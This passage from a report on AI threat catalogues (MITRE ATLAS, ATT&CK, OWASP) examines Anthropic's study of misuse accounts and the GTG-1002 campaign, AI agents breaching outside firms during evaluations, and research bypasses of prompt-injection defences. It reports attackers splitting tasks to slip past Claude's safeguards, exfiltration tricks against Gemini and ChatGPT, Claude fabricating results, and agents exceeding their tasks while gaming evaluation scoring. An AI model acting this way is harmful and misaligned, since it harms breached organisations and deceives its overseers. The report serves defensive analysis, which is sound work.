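| Versions 2.3.1 to 2.3.4 of an email connector contain malicious code | The assistant uses version 2.3.2 | Yes, so the team disables the connector |
| Version 3.1 of a PDF reader has a flaw, fixed in 3.2 | The assistant uses version 3.2.1 | No, unless an old copy is running elsewhere |
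| A public model contains a backdoor | The provider hasn't disclosed what its model is based on | Unknown, so the team asks the provider |
| Hidden instructions in uploaded files make assistants send email | No component matches | Yes, but the inventory can't show it |

In the last case, the team needs the table of permissions it made at the start, because most ATLAS case studies are about what a system can read and do. An inventory is useful for reports about a component, such as a CVE. The retailer needs both and can keep them in one file.

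The inventory must also stay accurate, and some components change without any action by the retailer. CrowdStrike describes an attacker who controls a tool's server and adds a hidden step that steals data. The agent picks up the new version automatically and keeps working as usual. The retailer can fix the versions of its tools where possible and store a hash of each tool's description to detect changes. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* lists a changed hash as a warning sign for the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Poisoning. For the rented model, OWASP recommends regularly sending the same test inputs and looking for changes in the answers.

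### Has any organisation changed a control because of these records?

No named organisation seems to have said publicly that a particular ATLAS record or OWASP entry led it to change a particular control. In the closest examples, organisations used the material in other ways. In a presentation on responding to AI incidents, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quoted OWASP's incident guide to explain that the term "AI incident" had no accepted definition. The OpenClaw project assigns ATLAS techniques to threats users report. Cunningham and Dotter credit companies with contributing to Secure AI, but don't describe any changes to those companies' own defences. Anthropic did improve its classifiers after finding attackers misusing its models, but that followed its own investigation.

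This doesn't show that nobody uses the catalogues. Companies rarely publish details of their defences, partly because attackers would read them. It can also be hard to tell where a control came from. Least privilege is much older than ATLAS or either OWASP list, so a developer who removes an assistant's permission to send email may have learned the idea elsewhere. The retailer could provide better evidence by publishing the record it read, the permission it changed, the dates, and how often the late-delivery attack worked before and after the change.

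Vendors' claims are much easier to find. Akamai says that its controls address the ATLAS technique for prompt injection and that its data-loss product addresses another technique. Much of its argument concerns employees who paste company data into chatbots, which is a real problem but doesn't require an attacker. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), a post for the same company, links the new OWASP list to Akamai's firewall for AI. Both pages explain where a product might help, but linking a product to an ATLAS or OWASP identifier doesn't show that it works.

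Even a product that runs tests may cover less than its labels suggest. The testing tool Promptfoo groups its tests by ATLAS tactic, including Resource Development, which in ATLAS means an attacker acquiring accounts, servers, datasets and the like. Promptfoo's tests for this tactic check whether a model refuses requests about cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. The retailer's assistant could pass all of them and still read the thief's uploaded file to the next customer who asks about a sofa. Before buying a product because of its ATLAS or OWASP coverage, the retailer could ask the vendor to run the late-delivery test 30 times and report how many emails got out and how many genuine ones the product blocked.

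## Can the catalogues describe attacks carried out by AI agents?

ATT&CK and ATLAS can describe most of the individual actions an AI agent takes during an attack. They are much worse at recording how much the agent decided for itself, and MITRE didn't design either catalogue for an agent that breaks into a system without an attacker telling it to.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested ATT&CK on 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of that version's tactics.

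Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

The study also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, matches with other threat intelligence |
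| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the harm, and access through a tool that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm from the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model's potential for misuse, not to a flaw with a CVE number.

Risk formulas often multiply their parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead because they wanted to notice cases where one is missing. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but nobody has seen them use it. If the account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact (invented numbers), it scores 60 instead of the zero that multiplying would give. The drawback is that a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded or was likely to.

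The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Using AI for lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk or skill. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation (0.27² ≈ 0.07). The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's summary, reprinted by IT-Online as *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

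### Why GTG-1002 looks ordinary on paper

The study's main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators told Claude they were doing defensive security testing.

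Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 but counted only 30 techniques for it. Dozens of medium-risk actors had comparable profiles, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.

In a hypothetical case, two intruders each scan a company's network, exploit a web server, try stolen passwords and copy a database. The first is a person who takes two weeks and reads the results before choosing each step. The second uses an AI agent that does it all in an afternoon. Both attacks use the same four techniques, but a company that reviews its alerts every morning has about a dozen chances to interrupt the first and perhaps none to interrupt the second.

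The table lists some facts about GTG-1002 that a list of techniques leaves out.

| Missing fact | What happened | Why a defender would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the steps | People picked the targets, and Claude decided what to probe next | A group may need fewer skilled people for each victim |
| Speed | Claude made several requests a second at peak times | Staff may have to act on an alert within minutes |
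| Scale | Claude worked on several targets at once | Other organisations may be under attack by the same group |
| Human approval | People approved the exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final theft of data | The attack may pause at these points |

In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

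ATT&CK has its own record of the campaign, which lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Claude's independence appears only in the descriptions of how each was used. Under Automated Collection, MITRE notes that Claude gathered large volumes of data without human direction, but an ordinary script that copies files could get the same identifier.

The two lists also differ on actions that ATT&CK covers well. Guru and colleagues mention remote logins over SSH, exploitation of remote services and archiving of stolen data, none of which is among MITRE's 26 entries. MITRE mentions lateral movement in its summary of the campaign, but none of the 26 entries seems to belong to that tactic. Someone searching ATT&CK for AI-assisted lateral movement could therefore miss the best-known case of it.

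MITRE could add some of the missing facts without defining new techniques. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Attack Flow project turns evidence from an incident into connected steps with added context. An analyst could record there who chose a step and how long it took.

### Weaknesses in the study

Guru and colleagues selected these 832 accounts because there was enough detail to match them to ATT&CK, so it is unsurprising that all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue. The sample can't show how often attackers do something that ATT&CK lacks. It also can't support the study's claim that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing, since it includes only some of the accounts Anthropic banned.

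The rise from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques barely changed. Many accounts may have been close to the boundary between low and medium risk. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of about six points would explain the change.

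Claude graded the attackers' technical skill, which is part of the threat score. When Guru and colleagues removed that grade, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). This result answers worries about the skill grade well, but Anthropic's classifiers and investigators supplied much of the remaining score. Guru and colleagues also list lateral movement among the activities with the highest "risk weight" in their scoring, so the link between lateral movement and high scores may be partly circular.

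Anthropic could see only what people did with Claude, and only when it caught them. Attackers can also use several companies' models in one operation. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes intrusions into Mexican government organisations in which the attacker used Claude to plan and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis. Neither company's records alone would cover the whole attack.

Anthropic treats the speed of GTG-1002's requests as proof that a model was working on its own, but a conventional script can also send several requests a second. Claude's adaptation to systems it hadn't expected is better evidence, though Anthropic's public report includes no logs that would let outsiders check it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for water companies after the Mexican intrusions, described AI-enabled attacks as "not yet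 autonomous or highly sophisticated". That judgement may fit the Mexican case better than GTG-1002.

Most of these problems do not weaken the criticism of ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues point out that version 18 had no identifier for an AI choosing targets or directing a whole attack, and anyone can check that against the catalogue without relying on the sample or the score.

### What Anthropic changed

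After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It published a report about two months after detection. The report contains no indicators, so other companies can't use it to search their logs, although Anthropic says it shares indicators with partners in government and industry.

In response to the wider study, Anthropic is also extending its automated checks to catch the techniques that go with high scores. It is developing ways to detect behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't name, such as an agent carrying out many steps by itself or deciding where to go next inside a network.

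Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme if they need help with work that attackers also do. Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks these measures stopped or how many legitimate users they blocked.

### ATT&CK's new AI techniques

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for autonomous behaviour that span the existing tactics. In June 2026 they said Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

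Version 20 of ATT&CK, released that October, addresses this only in part. It adds the Mexican government breach, apparently the same campaign that Dragos investigated, and several techniques involving AI. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, marks nine additions to the enterprise catalogue, including Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698). This matches MITRE's totals, which rose by five techniques and four sub-techniques. The number of tactics stayed at 15, and MITRE's summary of the release mentions no cross-cutting categories.

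Repeating Anthropic's study with the new version would take some work because MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in the study, and 84% of the accounts had used AI for it.

The new techniques also make the boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS less clear. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as MITRE's answer to attack paths that conventional security models don't fully capture, but ATT&CK now includes prompt injection, one of the most important of those paths. ATT&CK accepts only techniques that real attackers have used, which suggests that MITRE has evidence of prompt injection outside the laboratory.

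The two catalogues describe prompt injection slightly differently. ATT&CK lists it under Execution, the tactic for getting malicious code or commands to run. Under the ATLAS definition, which MITRE also uses in its D3FEND catalogue of defences, an injection can give an attacker a first foothold in a language model. The table suggests where to start for four kinds of attack, though MITRE has not published a rule for this.

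| Attack | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A group uses its own agent to break into a company's network | ATT&CK | The target is a conventional network |
| The same group tricks a commercial model into helping | ATLAS | The trick is an attack on the model |
| A criminal injects instructions into a company's assistant, then moves into its other systems | Both | The attack crosses from the AI system to the network |
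| A researcher plants false information in an agent's memory | ATLAS | It is a demonstration, and the agent is the target |

GTG-1002 belongs in the first two rows. MITRE's record mentions the false personas in its summary, but none of the 26 entries covers the deception of Claude. ATLAS's agent techniques mostly concern attacks on an organisation's own agent, so they wouldn't provide the missing description of an agent that the attacker controls.

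### When no attacker is behind the agent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Neither developer appears to have intended its models to attack real organisations.

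The catalogues' main terms don't all fit these incidents equally well.

| Term | GTG-1002 | An agent with no attacker behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The group that chose the targets | Unclear, because the agent acted but the developer set the task |
| Tactic | Getting into a victim's systems, for example | Still fits, even if the agent wants access only to do better on a test |
| Technique | What Claude did on the victim's systems | Still fits, because the same action can leave the same traces |
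| Vulnerability | A flaw in the victim's server | Fits a flaw in the victim's server, but not the agent's tendency to exceed its task |

The term "technique" is the easiest to keep, because a company whose server is under attack needs to recognise the intrusion and stop it whether a person or an AI agent started it.

The term "adversary" is harder to apply to AI agents. Defenders use profiles of hacking groups to predict what an intruder will do next, and ATT&CK has 182 of them. A profile would be little help against an agent that strayed from a test. It would be more useful for the victim to know which model the agent was, what task it had and who could turn it off.

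The word also affects how MITRE grades evidence. ATLAS grades a technique as Realized only if a real attacker has used it, so a technique used only by unsupervised agents might not qualify, even if it had caused serious damage.

The term "vulnerability" fits some of the causes, such as a badly isolated test environment, which its owner can fix. It fits less well for a model's tendency to go beyond its instructions, which may appear in only some runs and have no patch. The Rogue Agents entry in OWASP's Agentic Top 10 comes closer to describing that tendency, but it covers a type of risk and doesn't record what happened in a particular case.

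### Extend the catalogues or keep a separate record?

The best reason to extend ATT&CK and ATLAS is that victims often don't know at first who is attacking them. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could have recorded the techniques immediately, but if human and AI attackers had separate catalogues, it couldn't have known which to use.

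MITRE could handle this by letting "adversary" include an agent that acts outside its authority, and by adding a few optional fields to each step:

- whether a person, a script or a model chose it, with "unknown" as an option
- what evidence supports that choice
- how long it took
- whether a person approved it

Fields like these would probably work better than a new technique such as "autonomous orchestration". A victim can see from its logs that requests arrived quickly, but usually can't tell who or what decided to send them. The model's developer is more likely to know because it can see the instructions and the model's responses.

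However, a broader definition of "adversary" could include accidents that have little to do with security. An agent that deletes the wrong folder causes harm, but listing such accidents in ATT&CK would make the catalogue less useful to people who track hackers. Even for a real break-in, a list of techniques draws attention to the victim's defences, while the developer may need to change the test, the agent's permissions or how staff supervise it.

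A separate incident record can cover those causes without requiring an adversary. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is a partial model that organises the case by the harm, the AI's role, the industries involved and the people affected. It counts the case as an AI incident because the attackers stole data with AI's help, although they failed to reach the systems that control the water utility's equipment. The same headings would work if nobody had directed the AI. But the OECD's explanation is AI-generated, and the record's broad labels wouldn't help a defender find an intruder.

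A more useful record would also include the agent's task, its permissions, how long it ran before anyone noticed and what stopped it. The proposed SAFE exchange could collect these details because it wouldn't be limited to attacks.

For a case like Hugging Face, keeping both records and linking them with a shared incident number is better. The victim could publish the techniques as soon as it found them, so other companies could start checking their systems. The developer would have to complete most of the second record, because Hugging Face could not see what OpenAI had asked its agents to do.

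## What evidence is there that sharing improves defence?

It is fairly easy to show that the attacks in ATLAS can work and that some people use the catalogues, but much harder to show that using the catalogues prevents harm, because that requires comparing similar organisations with and without the shared records.

The idea that sharing improves defence combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

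- **The records are accurate.** Someone has to check them against logs or the original reports.
- **The records represent real attacks.** Someone has to compare them with a fair sample of what attackers do.
- **Defenders use the records.** Someone has to find out what defenders changed after reading them.
- **Using the records reduces harm.** Someone has to compare defenders who use them with similar ones who don't.

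Evidence for one claim doesn't support the others. For example, MITRE could accurately describe an attack that no criminal ever tries, and a company could spend months preparing for it without becoming any safer.

### Are the records accurate?

Readers can check most ATLAS case studies. Of the 60 most recent in MITRE's July 2026 data file, 56 link to at least one public source. The other four are exercises, two by Microsoft and one each by iProov and MITRE.

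The figures and dates need more care than the descriptions of methods. The poisoned OpenClaw skill reportedly had 4,000 downloads in an hour, but according to the ATLAS record, 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The 16 is the better starting point for estimating how many people a malicious skill might reach.

The ShadowRay record has a similar problem. It credits Oligo's researchers with an estimate that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion, and Colter and colleagues gave almost the same figure as the cost to the machines' owners. The machines' value doesn't measure the owners' losses, because an owner whose machine is hijacked to mine cryptocurrency loses computing time and perhaps data but keeps the machine.

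Some dates in the file are wrong or misleading. In December 2022 an attacker put a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, but the file dates the creation of MITRE's record to February 2022, ten months before the attack. It also dates the ShadowRay record to March 2025, although MITRE had presented the case the previous autumn. These dates don't affect a defender, but they matter to anyone measuring how quickly MITRE publishes.

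MITRE's record for EchoLeak, added in June 2026, is more reassuring. MITRE classes the case as an exercise and notes that there is no evidence of exploitation in the wild, which agrees with CISA's early assessment and contradicts Aviatrix's page.

OWASP's round-ups can be harder to check. The one for the second quarter of 2025 describes criminals using deepfake voices to get into bank accounts in Hong Kong, but identifies the victims only as "multiple banks employing voice authentication" (OWASP, 2025).

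These examples don't give an error rate. To measure one, someone would have to draw a random sample of records and check every step with the people who carried out or investigated the attack.

### How many ATLAS cases are real attacks?

MITRE labels each case study an incident or an exercise. Liaghati and Baker explain that an exercise is red teaming or a real-world demonstration. The July 2026 file has 68 case studies, 11 more than in May, though its last-modified date is still 27 May.

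The table covers the 60 numbered AML.CS0008 to AML.CS0067.

| Who reported the incident or carried out the exercise | Incidents | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| The system's owner or developer | 6 | 4 |
| A security company or outside response team | 8 | 24 |
| An independent researcher | 0 | 10 |
| A university or mixed research group | 0 | 5 |
| A government response team | 1 | 0 |
| A news outlet or MITRE | 0 | 2 |
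| **Total** | **15** | **45** |

MITRE assigned the labels, but grouping by source involves some judgement. For instance, Microsoft's Defender researchers count as the owner when they attacked Microsoft's software and as a security company when they attacked Anthropic's.

Three-quarters of these cases are exercises. Researchers also carried out at least four of the eight older cases, so incidents make up at most 19 of all 68 cases, or 28%.

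An incident in ATLAS doesn't always have a victim who lost something. In one, a man wearing wigs got past ID.me's checks and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Four others did much less damage or none:

- An attacker added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.
- Malware called Skynet contained a prompt injection aimed at AI malware detectors, which failed on the models that Check Point tried.
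- Altered phishing pages fooled one part of a commercial detector, and the other parts caught them.
- A criminal group was selling a deepfake tool, and the record describes how a buyer could use it.

The difference between exercises and incidents is clearest for prompt injection. At least 20 of the 45 exercises involve it, but none of the 15 incident descriptions shows an indirect injection causing a victim a loss. OWASP's data shows a similar difference, since prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incidents alone.

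The six incidents that owners reported came from Microsoft (twice), PyTorch, ID.me, AWS and Anthropic, which all build or run the technology involved. None came from an ordinary business, like the furniture retailer, that had bought an AI assistant. Security companies have more reason to publicise their cases. When Trend Micro announced its case study, it pointed out that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020.

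MITRE also selects cases for what they can teach defenders. Colter and colleagues wrote that a batch of new case studies was designed to inform organisations about the latest threats. This is a sensible aim for a catalogue, but it favours new attacks over common ones.

Even when victims report an attack, their reports may lack detail. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents from published and newly collected reports. It found that published reports often leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application, so it is unclear how others could avoid the same attack.

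### What nobody can conclude without a denominator

A catalogue gives the number of recorded cases, but not the number of attacks or of systems that attackers could have targeted. Before an attack appears in ATLAS, somebody has to notice it, publish it and get it past MITRE's review:

recorded cases = attacks × chance of being noticed × chance of publication × chance of acceptance

Suppose there are 1,000 prompt injections and 1% of them get through all three stages, while there are 100 thefts of access to a model and 20% get through. The catalogue would have ten injections and 20 thefts. It would make theft look twice as common, when injection was really ten times as common. (These numbers are invented.)

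The ATLAS counts therefore can't show how likely a company is to face an attack, how often attacks succeed, whether they are increasing or which controls work. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* reports that many incidents stem from organisations not following best practices in security and privacy. Testing whether basic security reduces incidents would require comparing victims with other companies. If, for example, 80% of victims had poor access control but so did 80% of all companies, the victims would be no different from everyone else in that respect.

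Percentages of recorded incidents are easy to misread for the same reason. Adversa AI, a security vendor, promotes a report by claiming that prompt injection causes over 30% of AI security failures. The claim is based on a finding that prompt-based exploits account for 35.3% of documented incidents. Even if that figure is right for the incidents Adversa collected, most failures may never have been documented.

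Researchers can sometimes measure how common a weakness is. For the case study it submitted, Trend Micro searched the internet for misconfigured container registries, which store packaged software. It found more than 8,000, and about 70% of them, or roughly 5,600, let strangers change their contents, so an attacker could have replaced files there. The search did not measure how many criminals used the weakness.

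### Who uses the catalogues?

There are many signs that people use ATLAS, but most are weak. MITRE says well over 100 government, academic and industry organisations collaborate on the project, but a collaborator may contribute a case study without changing its own defences.

The ATLAS data repository on GitHub had 85 stars (bookmarks) and 23 forks (copies that someone can modify) in November 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. These numbers are low for a well-known catalogue, but they probably leave out most users, since a single company could import the data into a product and pass it on to thousands of customers.

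Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, put ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its April technology review, which means it is worth looking into but not necessarily right for every client. Thoughtworks has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This experience is useful because Thoughtworks works with many companies, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

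Security firms also build on MITRE's work. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) combines incidents and research cases with MITRE mappings, then matches controls to threats and recommends what to log. It includes short response plans for a suspected prompt injection or data theft. A client could act on this advice without opening ATLAS, which is another reason visits and downloads are poor measures of its use.

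Red teams may have the most direct use for the records. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how they can chain ATLAS techniques. For example, a team poisons a document store, uses a jailbreak to get an agent to do more than it should, and then misuses the agent's tools to reach a database. The team takes the surrounding steps, such as abusing credentials, from ATT&CK. According to the review, basing tests on real cases and demonstrations makes scenarios easier to design. Researchers could check whether it also makes the tests better by giving ATLAS to only some of several equally skilled teams and counting the weaknesses each team finds.

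A good adoption survey would ask a random sample of organisations that run AI which record they last used and what they changed because of it. Asking whether a catalogue is important, as the 2022 survey of ATT&CK did, is less informative because organisations can value threat intelligence without using it well. In conventional security, a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey, reported by TechTarget, found that 85% of companies considered threat intelligence important but only 41% used it effectively to reduce risk. Assuming the 41% also considered it important, fewer than half of the companies that valued threat intelligence used it effectively.

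### Do the recommended mitigations work?

Following a shared record doesn't make a defender safer if the mitigation it recommends fails. Defences that block known injected prompts generally do much worse when testers adapt their attacks to the defence. MITRE's file includes three examples, two of them from the security blog Embrace the Red.

| Product | Defence | How the researchers got around it |
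|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | It couldn't use sensitive tools in the same turn of a conversation as it read untrusted text | Embrace the Red's hidden instructions delayed the action until the next turn |
| ChatGPT | It couldn't build or alter web addresses, so it couldn't add stolen data to them | Radware supplied a ready-made address for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them |
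| Google Bard | A content security policy limited where it could send requests | Embrace the Red received the data through a script on a Google-owned domain |

The Gemini case is relevant to the furniture retailer, which considered stopping its assistant from sending email after it reads a customer's file. The restriction would have to last for the rest of the conversation, because a thief could wait out one that lasted a single reply.

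Controls that don't rely on one model's judgement did better in two other cases. The phishing detector caught the altered pages because it had several parts. When researchers at Backslash Security got the coding assistant Cursor to attempt a malicious command, Cursor asked the user for permission first, though a hurried user might have agreed.

These cases can't give a success rate for any defence, because researchers are more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones. A defence that resisted 50 attempts may never appear in ATLAS.

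### What conventional threat intelligence suggests

Researchers have studied conventional threat intelligence for longer than intelligence on attacks against AI systems. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, because a network address or file hash is very different from a description of how to manipulate an agent.

Researchers often assume that sharing threat intelligence helps defenders. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, call it an "entirely reasonable premise" that up-to-date information about threats may help its recipients defend their systems. Jin, Kim and colleagues point out that few empirical studies have examined how well threat data mitigates attacks. They collected about 6 million pieces of data in the STIX format and measured their volume, timeliness, coverage and quality. These measures don't show what happened to the organisations that received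 the data.

Research on ATT&CK has a similar gap. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) reviews studies that tried to validate the catalogue's usefulness. One analysed vulnerabilities in three industrial control products, another used 207 recorded incidents to test a way of categorising privacy breaches, and a third simulated attacks on road tunnel systems. Studies like these can show that ATT&CK helps people describe or simulate an attack, but not that an organisation using it suffers fewer breaches.

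The clearest warning comes from *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020), which compared indicators from two leading commercial threat intelligence services with each other and with four open-source feeds. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* reports that the six sources rarely provided the same information. The few indicators that appeared in both commercial services reached the second a month after the first, on average.

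Small overlaps can mean that each source sees only a small part of the whole. If two feeds find indicators independently, a rough estimate of the total is:

total ≈ (indicators in feed A × indicators in feed B) ÷ indicators in both

In an invented example with 1,000 indicators in each feed and 20 in both, the estimated total would be about 50,000, and each feed would cover 2% of it. The estimate is too high if the feeds watch different attackers. A service specialising in banks and another specialising in hospitals could each cover its own field well and still have almost no indicators in common.

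Someone could use the same method to estimate the number of AI incidents by comparing ATLAS with another database, but the estimate would probably be too low rather than too high. AI incident databases often draw on the same sources, as ATLAS and AVID probably did for the Shanghai tax fraud. These shared sources increase the overlap, which lowers the estimated total.

ATLAS is also slower than the commercial feeds. Seven of the 15 incidents date from 2025 or later, and the median gap between the incident and the creation of its ATLAS record is about six months, though errors in MITRE's dates make this approximate. Some of the delay happens before MITRE can act. For example, MITRE dates the SesameOp attack, in which malware received commands through an OpenAI service, to July 2025. Microsoft published its account that November, and MITRE created the ATLAS record seven weeks later. Such delays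 matter less for techniques than for indicators.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers expected. They cared more about saving analysts' time than about detecting more threats, and mostly judged the services informally. ATLAS and OWASP could also save a team time, since it wouldn't have to compile its own list of attacks. That would be useful, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of successful attacks.

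### A study that could answer the question

A simple comparison of members and non-members of an exchange would be misleading, because companies that join tend to have larger security teams and might suffer less harm even without sharing. They may also notice more attacks, which would make sharing appear to increase incidents. A randomised trial would avoid both problems, and an exchange such as the proposed SAFE could run one.

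The units would be organisations that each run an AI agent with access to private data. When the exchange received a report of a new technique, it would choose half of them at random to get the full record immediately, including the recommended mitigations and a way to test them. The rest would get it 60 days later. The exchange would send urgent warnings to everyone and delay only the records of techniques that criminals didn't appear to be using, to avoid leaving anyone exposed to a known danger.

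After 30 days, testers who didn't know which group an organisation was in would attack a copy of its agent. They would write new versions of the attack, because an organisation could pass a test that used the published example by blocking that one prompt. The main outcome would be the share of organisations where at least one attack succeeded within a fixed number of attempts. The testers would also give each agent ordinary tasks, since an organisation could otherwise do well by disabling its agent's useful features.

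Real incidents would be a more convincing outcome, but they are too rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of organisations in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares with a bad outcome in the two groups. If a report cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 2%, as in the email assistant example, the trial would need about 590 organisations in each group, and the delayed group would have to go a full year without the record. If the outcome is failing the test, and early access cuts the failure rate from 60% to 40%, about 95 organisations in each group would be enough. NVIDIA's alliance has more than 120 members, so even the smaller trial, with about 190 organisations in total, would probably need some from outside it.

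Information could leak between the groups, which would make sharing look less effective than it is. A member might forward the record, or a supplier might fix the agents of customers in both groups. To limit this, the exchange could label the record TLP:AMBER+STRICT during the trial and put all of a supplier's customers in the same group, although the trial would need more organisations if customers were grouped this way.

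For outsiders to check the result, the exchange would have to release, without names:

- how many organisations and agents were in each group, and how many dropped out
- when each organisation received and opened the record
- which controls it changed, and when
- how many test attacks the testers tried on each agent, and how many succeeded
- how many real attacks each organisation noticed and how many it stopped

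The dates and changes would help explain a disappointing result. If organisations opened the record but changed nothing, the exchange might need to write clearer instructions. If they made the recommended changes and the attacks still worked, MITRE or OWASP would need to recommend something else.
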